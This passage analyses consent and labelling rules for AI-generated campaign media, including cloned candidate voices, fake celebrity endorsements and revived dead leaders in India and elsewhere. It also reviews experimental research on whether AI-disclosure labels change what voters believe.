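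The instruction became less clear when officials repeated it. Before Tamil Nadu's 2026 election, the state's chief electoral officer issued guidelines on AI-generated content. Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* (2026) summarizes them as requiring the creator to "make the disclosure if the content misrepresented identity, voice or appearance without consent". Someone probably merged two separate instructions, one against impersonation and one about naming the creator. Read literally, the newspaper version would permit impersonation as long as the creator disclosed it, so a party that relied on it would get the rule wrong.

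Section 115B of South Australia's electoral law, inserted by the *Electoral (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2024* (2024), makes it an offence to distribute an artificially generated electoral advertisement that shows a real person performing an act they did not perform. Written consent from each person depicted is a defence, and the defendant has to prove it. Consent does not count if the campaign obtained it by duress or deception, or if the person is under 17 or has a cognitive impairment. The state's electoral commission presents consent as a requirement rather than a defence, telling campaigners that AI-generated advertisements are prohibited unless they are clearly labelled and the people depicted have consented.

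The prosecution does not have to show that consent was missing or that anybody was likely to be misled. A campaign without a signed document has no consent defence, even if the person did agree. The consent must be to the *distribution* of the advertisement, so a clip of the person agreeing to the cloning would probably not be enough. A party that released a video like the one of the ailing Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee would need his signature to use the defence.

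Here is how the two consent provisions treat the same material, leaving aside the separate labelling duties:

| Material | ECI clause | South Australia, section 115B |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's ad in her own cloned voice | No breach | Lawful if she consented in writing |
| An actor's cloned endorsement, made without asking him | Breach if likely to mislead | Offence |
| The same endorsement with a clear AI label | Doubtful, since the label may prevent deception | Offence |
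| An obvious AI cartoon of a rival dancing | No breach | Offence, on the wording |

The last row shows the drawback of the South Australian approach. Its definition of a simulated person covers any depiction that purports to be a particular real person, however unrealistic, and a rival is unlikely to sign a consent form for satire. The ECI clause avoids this problem but is weaker on labelled fakes. A rule could combine the two approaches by applying only to realistic depictions and requiring the campaign to prove consent.

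In March 2026 New South Wales made it an offence to publish, during election periods, digitally generated material that depicts a real person doing something they did not do, according to Biometric Update's summary in *NSW criminalizes political deepfakes ahead of 2027 elections* (2026). Under that wording alone, a candidate who dubs her own speech commits the offence, so any law that copies it needs an exception for consent. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) deliberately rejects consent as a defence.

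### Endorsers

In April 2024, fake videos showed Bollywood stars Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan criticizing Prime Minister Modi and supporting the opposition Congress party. Both men complained to the police that they had not consented. The Singh video reused a genuine interview in which he had praised Modi. Khan's spokesperson said Khan had never endorsed a party in his 35-year career, though he had appeared in the Election Commission of India's public awareness campaigns.

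If the videos helped anyone, they helped the Congress party, but this does not prove that the party made them. If it had commissioned or approved them, they would have been both hostile deepfakes and candidate-authorized synthetic media. The party's consent would not have counted, because the faces and voices belonged to other people.

When a campaign clones its own candidate, her consent is easy to presume because she has an obvious motive to agree and can object publicly if she did not. An actor has no such obvious motive. His name is valuable to the campaign partly because he has a reputation outside politics, and a false endorsement may ruin that reputation with half his audience before he hears about it and can object.

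An endorser's consent also protects voters. An endorsement is a claim that a person supports a party. If Khan did not support Congress, that claim was false, and an "AI-generated" label would not have corrected it. Viewers could reasonably have thought the label meant that Khan had let the campaign use his face without filming him, as Rathore did.

A sound rule would require a campaign to hold the endorser's written consent before it publishes anything. The consent should name the party and the message, because someone who agrees to encourage people to vote has not necessarily agreed to tell them whom to vote for. The same duty should apply when a campaign reposts an endorsement made by someone else. South Australia gives a defence to a distributor who had no part in the content and could not reasonably be expected to have known that it broke the rule. A volunteer forwarding a clip could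 often use this defence, but a party headquarters would have more trouble because it could have checked with the endorser's representatives.

### Consent from the person who answers the phone

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice suggested that they save their votes for the general election. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) unanimously confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that this includes AI-generated voices. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that such calls remain legal under the same restrictions as other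 recorded calls, although the FCC's press release was headlined "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal".

A campaign that uses a clone of its own candidate's voice to call a cellphone needs the prior express consent of the person it is calling, even though the candidate has agreed to the cloning. A supporter who writes her number on a campaign sign-up form has probably given that consent, but buying a number from a data broker does not provide it. The message must also identify who is responsible for the call. A campaign can make up to three noncommercial calls to a landline in 30 days without consent, provided that it offers an opt-out. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful, so ten thousand unlawful calls could cost a campaign $5 million or more.

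Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC on 31 August 2026 to drop the consent requirement for political calls to cellphones, including calls with AI-generated voices. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) describes the conditions the group proposed: at most three calls from the same caller in 30 days, an automated opt-out, a do-not-call list for each caller, and no charge to the recipient. None of these conditions would require the caller to tell the voter that the voice is a clone.

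The group argues that the rule chills political speech and that an exemption would help it reach voters in more languages. It also points out that the FCC already allows automated calls without consent to landlines, and to cellphones about package deliveries. The landline comparison is fairly strong, since a voter with only a cellphone is no more or less interested in politics than one with a landline. The package comparison is weak, because people who get delivery calls are usually expecting a package.

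The proposed limit is also looser than it sounds because it applies to each caller, so ten campaigns and committees could together call the same voter 30 times a month. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that FCC commissioner Anna Gomez predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that an AI system talking live with voters could make false promises about a candidate.

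As of 20 October 2026, the consent rule was still in force and the petition was pending. A campaign planning calls should check the FCC's docket 02-278 for any later decision. The 2024 ruling also has less authority in court since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private lawsuits under the Act need not follow the FCC's interpretation of it. A judge could therefore decide afresh whether a cloned voice is "artificial", though it seems hard to argue that it is not.

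Voters can also withdraw consent. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for its meeting of 30 September 2026, would let callers designate a single method for withdrawing it. Callers could also treat a refusal of one category of informational call as applying only to that category. The draft defines informational calls as those that neither advertise nor sell, which seems to include most calls asking for votes.

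South Australia bars parties, candidates and members of parliament from making automated opinion polling calls or calls that contain a pre-recorded message about a state election, even to voters who would agree to receive them. An AI agent that composes its sentences during the call and asks for a vote, not an opinion, does not clearly fall into either group. A rule-maker copying this law should add "or artificially generated" after "pre-recorded".

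India has no close equivalent of the American consent rule for political calls. The telecom regulator lets subscribers block commercial communications, but its 2018 regulations define these mainly in terms of selling goods, services and investments, which does not fit requests for votes well. The ECI requires parties to have bulk voice messages certified before sending them, but certification checks the content of the message and does not involve asking voters whether they want the call. The ECI's labelling instructions also cover audio. When the data protection duties take effect in May 2027, parties may have to justify how they obtained and used phone numbers.

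### What the candidate's consent leaves out

A candidate who has signed a detailed agreement, approved the script and heard a sample has given up only her own claim to control her voice. She cannot consent for voters who misunderstand what they are hearing, such as iToConnect's listeners, who believed the candidate had phoned them in person.

Campaigns have always imitated personal contact, and few people complain about letters with printed signatures. But most people know that a politician does not sign a hundred thousand letters by hand, and they can recognize an ordinary recorded call because it is the same for everyone. A cloned voice that says the voter's name removes that clue. Voters may treat a personal call as evidence that the candidate cares about them, and that evidence is false even if every sentence in the script is true.

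Recipient consent does not fill the gap either, because someone can agree to calls from a campaign without knowing that the voice will be a clone. In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules for AI-generated calls that would require callers to disclose the use of AI both when they ask for consent and during the call. The disclosure during the call matters more, because people forget what they ticked on a form months ago, and in many Indian households one person gives the number and another answers the phone.

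### The dubbed speech and the phone call

In item (a) of the invented campaign, the Hindi speech dubbed into Tamil, there is little doubt that the candidate consents, but she may not know what she is consenting to. She should read and approve a back-translation, and the campaign should log her approval with the hash of the finished file. The campaign should also check who else speaks in the recording. Dubbing systems clone each speaker's voice separately, so if a local ally introduces her, the campaign needs his consent too.

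In South Australia she would be wise to sign a written consent to the video's distribution. The picture is a real recording, but the new voice is wholly generated, and a court could find that the voice alone brings the video under section 115B.

She should approve the script and the list of languages for item (b), the call in her cloned voice, and her staff should listen to a few hundred randomly chosen calls, plus some with unusual names. In India the campaign would also need to have the message certified. In the United States it would have to remove every cellphone number whose owner had not agreed to such calls, and in South Australia it could not make the call at all.

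## Using the face and voice of a dead leader

A dead leader cannot sign an agreement, check a translation or listen to a sample of calls. Indian parties have still recreated the faces and voices of dead leaders, most often in Tamil Nadu, where film stars and orators dominated politics for decades. The Chennai commentator Sumanth Raman has argued that such leaders remain useful because "they continue to be more popular than the living ones".

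### Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa

M. Karunanidhi, who led the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK) and served five terms as Tamil Nadu's chief minister, died in 2018. On 23 January 2024, an AI-generated video of him was shown at the launch of a colleague's autobiography. In the eight-minute speech, he congratulated the author, T. R. Baalu, and praised his son M. K. Stalin, then chief minister. Al Jazeera's *How AI is resurrecting dead Indian politicians as election looms* (2024) reports that Baalu's team approved the video, local party workers supplied the script, and party officials vetted it. Senthil Nayagam's firm Muonium trained the voice on public recordings and made Karunanidhi look as he did in the 1990s. The script credited Stalin with helping people during the Covid-19 pandemic, which began after Karunanidhi died.

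Two days earlier, the DMK had opened its general election campaign with a youth conference in Salem that drew 500,000 people. The party's digital wing played a three-minute video there in which Karunanidhi complained that the BJP had eroded states' rights. Both videos carried clear AI labels, according to Al Jazeera. Later, at the DMK's 75th anniversary celebrations, the organizers placed an empty chair beside Stalin's and projected a speaking Karunanidhi, according to The Federal's *AI-driven political campaigns heat up Tamil Nadu 2026 election battle*.

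The DMK's rival, the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (AIADMK), responded with a clip in the cloned voice of its late leader J. Jayalalithaa, which it played at party headquarters on her birthday, 24 February 2024. India TV (2024) quotes the opening, in which she thanks "this technology" for the chance to speak. She then recalls the party's welfare schemes and, as Deccan Herald reported, asks the public to support the general secretary, Edappadi K. Palaniswami. The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024) adds that she calls the state government "corrupt and useless".

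Palaniswami became leader only after Jayalalithaa died, so she never had the chance to back him in that role. Her former aide V. Sasikala still commands some of the loyalty that Jayalalithaa inspired, according to South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* (2025). The clip therefore favored one side in a dispute over who inherits the party.

### A father, a president and a founder

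H. Vasanthakumar, a Congress member of parliament for Kanniyakumari, died of Covid-19 in August 2020. His son Vijay Vasanth won the seat in 2021 and defended it in 2024. Four days before voting began in 2024, a video appeared on Instagram of the father asking people to vote for his son. Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya report in *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* that, according to Vasanth's spokesperson, Vasanth's team made the video.

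In the video, the father acknowledges his death, telling voters that he has "departed physically" but remains with them "emotionally", and he calls Vijay his heir, according to The News Minute's *Kanniyakumari Congress candidate has his deceased father's deepfake campaigning for him*. The Quint's fact-checkers still ran the video through two detection tools and reported that it was a deepfake.

In Kerala, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) used the late chief minister E. K. Nayanar in a 28-second Instagram story to support a parliamentary candidate. Mathrubhumi reported that the party later recreated him, including his jokes, to invite members to a party conference in Kollam. The stakes were much lower in the conference video, because the party could have sent the invitation under its own name, and using Nayanar does little harm even if he would have declined to give it.

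Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024) describes a BJP montage of Modi's achievements that used a clone of the late singer Mahendra Kapoor's voice. The DMK can at least claim that Karunanidhi belonged to the party, but the BJP could make no similar claim about Kapoor.

In Indonesia's best-known case, Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted a video in early 2024 of the dictator Suharto asking people to vote for Golkar's candidates. Suharto ruled for about three decades and died in 2008. Aksa said that the video was made with AI. Suharto had used Golkar to hold power, so the endorsement was plausible. But many Indonesians remember his rule for its killings and corruption, and the video let the party use his popularity without answering for them.

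In September 2025, ahead of the 2026 state election, the actor C. Joseph Vijay's party, Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), which was about a year and a half old, released a video in which a synthetic C. N. Annadurai endorses Vijay. Annadurai founded the DMK in 1949, became chief minister in 1967 and died in 1969, five years before Vijay was born.

The video runs for two minutes and 32 seconds, according to NDTV's *DMK's Annadurai 'Endorses' Vijay In AI Video, DMK Says 'Cheap Tactic'*. In it, Annadurai likens the young people behind Vijay to those who carried him to power in 1967. He then accuses the politicians who ruled in his name of working for their sons, an attack on the DMK, the party he founded. A DMK spokesperson called it "a deepfake video and a cheap tactic".

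That same week, Stalin had also posted an AI video of Annadurai on Annadurai's birthday. Lokmat Times' *CM Stalin pays tribute to DMK founder Annadurai with AI-generated video* (2025) describes it as a tribute captioned in Stalin's own words. There is a fair distinction between showing a founder and having him endorse someone, but the DMK could not rely on it because it had already used Karunanidhi's likeness to endorse Stalin.

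### The video of Modi's mother

On 10 September 2025, before the state election in Bihar, the Congress party's Bihar unit posted a 36-second AI video in which a man resembling Prime Minister Modi dreams that his late mother, Heeraben, scolds him for using her name in politics. The Statesman's *Patna HC terms Congress AI video on PM Modi a rights violation* reports the party's defence that the video showed a mother advising her son on a ruler's duty. BOOM's *FIR Filed Against Congress for AI Clip on PM Modi, Late Mother* reports that Delhi police opened a case that included forgery and defamation after a complaint from a BJP official in the city.

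On 17 September the Patna High Court ruled on a petition from a member of the public, Vivekanand Singh. The operative part of the order, as quoted in LiveLaw's *Patna High Court Directs Removal Of Bihar Congress's AI-Video*, barred Meta, Google and X from circulating the video until further orders. Several newspapers reported instead that the court had ordered Congress to remove it. The party's Bihar unit did delete it, according to Patna Press' *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi's Mother* (2025).

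The order does little to settle what rights the dead have. According to SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi* (2025), the court relied on constitutional guarantees of dignity and equality and on a provisional finding that the video humiliated "a sizeable class of persons". The quoted passage does not identify that class. Modi is alive and the video also depicted him, so the court could have protected his dignity without deciding anything about his mother's. The order was interim, and the judges listed the case for another hearing in October.

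The same technique produced the video of Vasanthakumar. The obvious difference is that his family approved of that video, while the other outraged the BJP's supporters. A rule requiring the family's permission would match most people's instincts about these two videos. But it would also let a dead politician's children veto any critical or satirical AI portrayal of him, and in Indian politics the children often hold office.

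### What the law protects after death

Indian courts have mostly held that privacy and personality rights end at death. Personality rights are a person's rights to control how others use their name, face and voice. In 2025, the Madhya Pradesh High Court dismissed a petition to stop the release of *Haq*, a film inspired by Shah Bano, whose claim for maintenance from her former husband led to a famous Supreme Court judgment in 1985. The petitioner said she was Shah Bano's daughter and only surviving heir. The court held that neither kind of right survives death, as the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *MP High Court Dismisses Plea Against Film "Haq"* (2026) explains.

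The Madras High Court had reached a similar conclusion about Jayalalithaa in 2021. Her niece objected to a film and a web series about her, and the judges held that a person's privacy and reputation end at death and do not pass to heirs as property does. The Delhi High Court took the same view in 2023, when the father of the late actor Sushant Singh Rajput tried to stop a film. Under these rulings, the AIADMK did not need the niece's permission to clone Jayalalithaa's voice.

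A campaign clone differs from those cases, though. In a film, an actor plays the dead person, and the makers of *Haq* told the court that a spoken disclaimer of one minute and 16 seconds preceded their film. They also drew on public records. A cloned endorsement is not based on any record, and viewers may mistake it for the real person. A court could find that another law forbids the deception but still hold that the heirs inherited no rights.

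Defamation is the main exception. Indian criminal law can treat an accusation against a dead person as defamation if it would have harmed the person's reputation in life and the accuser meant it to hurt the person's relatives. A flattering video that asks people to vote for the dead leader's son meets neither condition. As of September 2026, India had no single law on cloning a person's face or voice, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026).

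The ECI's October 2025 advisory is hard to apply to dead leaders because it depends on the depicted person's consent and has no rule on who can consent for someone who has died. Read literally, it covers every recreation of a dead leader that is likely to mislead, even if the family approves. An official could equally read "person" as a living person and find that the consent clause does not apply. TVK released its Annadurai video a month before the advisory, so the video did not test either reading.

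Several US states let heirs control a dead person's publicity rights, which cover commercial use of the name, face and voice. The protection lasts 40 years after death in New York, 50 in Texas and 70 in California. These laws deal mainly with merchandise and advertising, and they exempt most political uses. California's general provision exempts use in connection with a political campaign, Texas exempts material that is primarily political or newsworthy, and New York exempts works of political value. California added a separate provision on digital replicas in 2024, with its own exceptions, so a campaign there should check both. The heirs of a dead governor could probably stop a company from selling mugs with his face on them, but they would have much more trouble stopping an ad in which his digital replica endorses a candidate.

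Brazil's TSE bans deepfakes in campaigns even when somebody has authorized them, and the ban expressly covers dead people.

### Who could agree

The best person to consent is the leader, while alive. India's data protection law offers a possible model, because it will let people nominate someone to exercise their data rights after death. A politician could sign a document that names a decision-maker, limits the clone to certain purposes and sets an end date. This could reasonably cover party anniversaries or readings of the politician's own speeches. It would be much weaker as consent to endorsements, because the politician would be agreeing to back people they had never assessed, on issues that had not yet arisen.

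A clone can hurt the leader's relatives, so WITNESS's suggestion that makers contact the family or estate is sound as a minimum. But a relative's agreement is weak evidence of the leader's opinion, and in politics the relative may benefit from the clone. M. K. Stalin and Vijay Vasanth both gained when clones of their fathers praised them. Families can also be divided. Karunanidhi's party expelled his elder son, M. K. Alagiri, in 2014, while Karunanidhi still led it, yet a video of a cloned Karunanidhi endorsing Alagiri would also have had a son's consent, from Alagiri himself.

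The party knows the leader's positions and often holds the archive, but its current leaders are the people who want the endorsement. Giving the party control would also settle old disputes in their favour. Under such a rule, the DMK could have vetoed TVK's video because Annadurai founded the DMK, but the AIADMK, which broke away from the DMK, carries "Anna" in its name and could also claim him.

So nobody can agree to a *new* endorsement on the leader's behalf. A clone could still recite words the leader really said or wrote, because the record can take the place of approval. Karunanidhi was a poet and screenwriter, and the DMK could use his published work for many anniversaries.

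### The arguments over revival

Amber Sinha, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, told Al Jazeera that using AI to ascribe opinions to a dead person is very different from using it for a living person who has approved the content. A living candidate who approves a speechwriter's draft takes responsibility for it and can later retract it, but nobody can do that for Karunanidhi.

People who make these videos reply that parties have always spoken for the dead. One AI strategist, whom South First calls Shantanu, said politicians used to tell crowds what an old leader "would have wanted", and now they can make a video of the leader saying it. Sinha compares the videos to the Congress party's long use of photographs of Jawaharlal Nehru and Indira Gandhi, but thinks synthetic speech goes several steps further.

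Sinha's argument is stronger. When Stalin tells a crowd that his father would be proud of him, listeners know he has an interest in saying so and can discount the claim. The video makes his father appear to say it, which obscures Stalin's role. Nayagam told Al Jazeera that attributing statements to a particular person "gives more value" to them. That added value comes from the reputation of someone who had no part in the statement.

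A viewer can know that a leader is dead and still mistake a new video for an old one. This weakens a stronger defence of these videos, that everybody knows the leader is dead. Few viewers can have thought that any of the leaders was alive, since the recreated Jayalalithaa thanked the technology, the recreated Vasanthakumar mentioned his own death, and Karunanidhi's videos carried labels. But Frieda Devadasan, a 56-year-old housekeeper in Chennai, saw the book launch on television during a tea break and assumed that the channel was replaying old footage. She learned the truth days later, according to Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* (2024). The speech praised things Stalin had done after his father's death, but someone half-watching may not notice that the dates don't fit. Devadasan was more thrilled than upset, and she is only one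 viewer, but the mistake is easy to make, and a script that mentions the death guards against it better than a label in the corner.

Even a viewer who knows that AI made the video may take it as a fair guess at the leader's views. The Annadurai video gains credibility from real history, since he opposed the imposition of Hindi and his generation of Tamil leaders opposed alcohol. But no evidence could exist for its claim that he would prefer Vijay to his own party. NDTV noted that the video attacked the DMK but not the AIADMK, which fuelled speculation that Vijay was leaving room for an alliance. The AIADMK did not exist in Annadurai's lifetime, so he had no reason of his own to spare it.

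Competing videos of the same dead leader could become less persuasive to people who follow politics closely. If one party's Annadurai praises Vijay and another's praises Stalin, these voters may learn that a revived leader can be made to say whatever the client wants. But a voter who receives only one party's video on WhatsApp will not see the contradiction. Parties that have no famous dead leader, or cannot afford to revive one, cannot compete in this way.

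### Whether it moves voters

Most claims about the effect on voters are opinion. Waghre considers it unclear how persuasive revived politicians are. The political scientist Sandeep Shastri told South First that the nostalgia would work less well on people under 30 and that AI strengthens existing loyalties more than it changes preferences. The point about age is plausible, since a 25-year-old in 2026 was a teenager when Karunanidhi died and was born decades after Annadurai's death.

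The visible reactions don't show how voters in general responded to these videos. A youth conference of DMK supporters applauded the recreated Karunanidhi, and YouTube commenters wrote "super", but Raman thought the video went to party men, "so they lapped it up". Election results are no better as evidence of the videos' effect. Vijay is now chief minister, according to ThePrint's *Tamil Nadu Crime Branch-CID registers case over AI deepfake videos* (2026), but he was a film star with a mass following before anyone cloned Annadurai. Vijay Vasanth had won his seat by more than 137,000 votes three years before his father's video.

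A useful experiment would show some voters a synthetic clone of the dead leader delivering a message, others an old photograph of the leader while a living party official reads the same message, and others only the official reading it. If the photograph worked as well as the clone, parties would lose little by giving up the clone.

### The father's video

Item (c) of the invented campaign is the 20-second video in which the candidate's late father asks for votes. Indian court rulings suggest that her relatives could not block it by claiming to have inherited his privacy or personality rights. She should still get written agreement from his other close relatives, and drop the video if one of them objects, because a family dispute mid-campaign would hurt her more than the video could help.

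Under the ECI's advisory, her safest course is to make sure the video could not mislead anyone. A line such as "I died in 2019, and my daughter's team wrote these words" takes about four seconds in English, a fifth of the video. It also identifies who wrote the script, which Vasanthakumar's script did not do in the passages newspapers quoted. The line may well spoil the effect, but only if the effect depended on viewers forgetting who was speaking.

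The script should also stay within what her father is recorded as saying. If he told an interviewer that he hoped she would enter politics, she can use that interview instead of a clone. If he never mentioned it, or if he left office in a different party from hers, she would be inventing his most important opinion. She could instead spend the 20 seconds on real footage of him at work and ask for the votes herself, and in Brazil she would have to do something similar.

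## Whether a label changes what voters believe

A candidate could release a synthetic video of her late father that opens with him saying that he died in 2019 and that her team wrote his words. Some viewers would still conclude that he wanted them to vote for her. Others would understand the disclosure but vote for her anyway because they enjoyed seeing him again.

Whether a label works depends on which outcome is measured: whether voters notice it, believe the content is synthetic, believe the content's claims, or change an attitude or a vote. A label can succeed on one of these and have no effect on another.

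### Which false beliefs a label could correct

A voter who watches item (a) of the invented campaign, the Hindi speech dubbed into Tamil, may believe that the candidate speaks Tamil. A notice that AI translated her speech can correct that. The voter is right that she gave the speech and holds the opinions in it, but a bare "AI-generated" label could lead the voter to think that she never gave it, which is a worse mistake than believing she speaks Tamil.

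The phone call, item (b), makes listeners believe that the candidate called them personally. A spoken notice can correct that belief directly if they hear it, but it may not remove the feeling of having received personal attention.

A viewer of the father's video, item (c), may assume that the footage is old, as Frieda Devadasan did in Chennai, or that the father endorsed his daughter. A label saying that AI made the video addresses the first mistake. To stop believing in the endorsement, the viewer has to infer from the label that the father never said the words, and then that he might not have agreed.

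Most experiments test labels on hostile deepfakes or false claims, so any fall in belief counts as a success. A good label on the dubbed speech would make voters less likely to believe that the candidate speaks Tamil, without weakening their belief that she made the promises in it.

### Noticing the label

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reports the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at AI-generated and real faces. Some faces had no label, and others were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", not always truthfully. Labelled faces produced a stronger early brain response associated with attention, and people's eyes stopped on them more often but more briefly. Brain responses to AI-generated and real faces did not differ. People evidently notice a label beside a face they have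 agreed to look at, but someone scrolling through WhatsApp may not.

Surveys usually ask people afterwards whether they saw a label, which can overstate noticing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it, and 97.8 percent of them recalled the label. But 29.5 percent of the people who had seen no label also remembered one. If $p$ is the share who recall a label and $g$ is the share who falsely remember one, a standard correction for guessing is

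$$\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

The corrected figure is 97 percent, so almost everyone did notice the label. The correction matters more for a weaker label. If 60 percent of people recalled it and the rate of false memories were the same, only about 43 percent would have noticed it.

Few labels in real campaigns are as prominent as that card and banner. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a small banner appeared below each image, and some participants wrote that they had missed it at first. Phone calls have no banner, and none of the experiments here tested a spoken notice. A person who picks up late or talks over the greeting may never hear one.

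### Believing that the content is synthetic

People readily believe labels on text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short message, written by the AI model GPT-4o, supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Without a label, 31 percent thought AI was the author, 39 percent thought a human was, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6 percent believed AI had written it.

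Readers of a plain paragraph have almost nothing but the label to go on, while viewers of a video can also look at the person in it, and many trust their eyes more than the label. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing. In two experiments with Americans (175 people in 2022 and 275 in 2023), a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. In a third, with 223 British participants in 2024, a fictional vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Before the video, some participants read a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term.

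Of the participants who received this warning and then watched the deepfake, 69, 82 and 60 percent in the three experiments believed it was fake. When those who believed it was fake explained why, 62 to 80 percent pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only 20 to 43 percent cited the warning.

Better clones may therefore make labels less convincing. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed the warning before genuine videos, which are a reasonable stand-in for a flawless clone. In the experiment with the official, viewers rated how likely the genuine video was to be fake on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.97 after the warning and −0.18 after a general reminder that deepfakes exist. In the experiment with the influencer, the warning made no clear difference. The average was −0.39 with it and −0.60 without it, so both groups leaned towards thinking the video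 was real. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports that visible flaws in a deepfake make its message less credible, so a clone with fewer flaws is also more likely to be believed.

The warning in these experiments appeared to come from a social media platform. Voters have more reason to believe a candidate who labels her own video, because she has little reason to call a genuine speech synthetic. The exception is a candidate who wants to disown a damaging real recording, like the client who asked Divyendra Singh Jadoun to make one look fake.

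Training is an alternative to labels. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five kinds of short lesson on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to recognize deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without making them distrust real ones. Several of the lessons taught people to look for errors, which new models make less often. Recognizing a deepfake also doesn't tell voters whether the candidate approved it.

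### Believing what the content claims

Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment shows that doubting a video is different from doubting its message. Its control group watched the official's confession with a slot machine drowning out the incriminating words. The ratings below run from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

| Shown before the video | Is the official guilty? | Is the video a deepfake? |
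|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Control video, no warning | −0.29 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, so the warning removed a little over 60 percent of the video's influence. The general reminder removed nearly as much, even though it did not make viewers more likely to think this particular video was fake. It seems to have made them warier of video as evidence.

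The video also influenced people who accepted that it was fake. In the first experiment, 52 participants received the specific warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and 28 of the 52 based their verdict on what the official said in the video.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that using a fictional official was an awkward feature of their design. Participants judged him from a fake video within an invented story, and some may have treated his confession as a clue they were meant to use. That reading is plausible, and a larger sample would not rule it out.

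*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used many more participants, 1,250 British adults in each of two experiments, but the case was again fictional. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician. Some were warned that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was "likely to be false". They rated the politician less guilty than viewers who were not warned, but guiltier than a control group that saw no video.

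In the first of these experiments, the warning accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in whether people thought the video was fake, leaving aside variation due to the other factor tested, and about 13 percent of the variation in their judgments of guilt. In the second, the figures were 18 and 6 percent. Both times the warning affected beliefs about the video more than judgments of guilt. When Spearing and colleagues also introduced the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions, that and the warning together only halved the effect of the video.

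In a side result, participants were more inclined to believe the witness, and less inclined to think she was fake, when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people may notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is familiar. If so, Tamil voters could hear problems in a Tamil dub that the candidate's Hindi-speaking staff would miss.

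Wittenberg and colleagues tested images with milder labels, like those platforms attach. They showed 7,579 Americans posts with AI-generated images that fact-checkers had already found misleading, such as Donald Trump confronting police officers. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 44th percentile of belief. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and said the image "could mislead people" lowered it by 0.34.

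Wittenberg and colleagues found that the plain AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post. This offers some reassurance to campaigns that worry labels might stop a video from spreading, but the study measured stated intentions, not actual sharing.

### When the claim is true

Those images were all misleading, so lower belief in them was an improvement. Authorized clones will often make true claims, such as a candidate's real position on water supply, and the evidence on labeling true claims is mostly about text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines, whether true or false and whether written by a human or an AI. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they assumed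 that AI had written the headlines entirely.

Their sample may not represent the whole population. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, repeated the test in mid-2024 with a probability sample, in which the survey company picks addresses at random so that every household has a known chance of selection. They had 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small AI icon.

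The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or about 4 percent of the scale's range. Interest in the policy fell by 0.096 on a four-point scale. The label had no detectable effect on support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among participants who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI, which implies a drop of roughly 0.24 without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The drop may also shrink as AI becomes more familiar.

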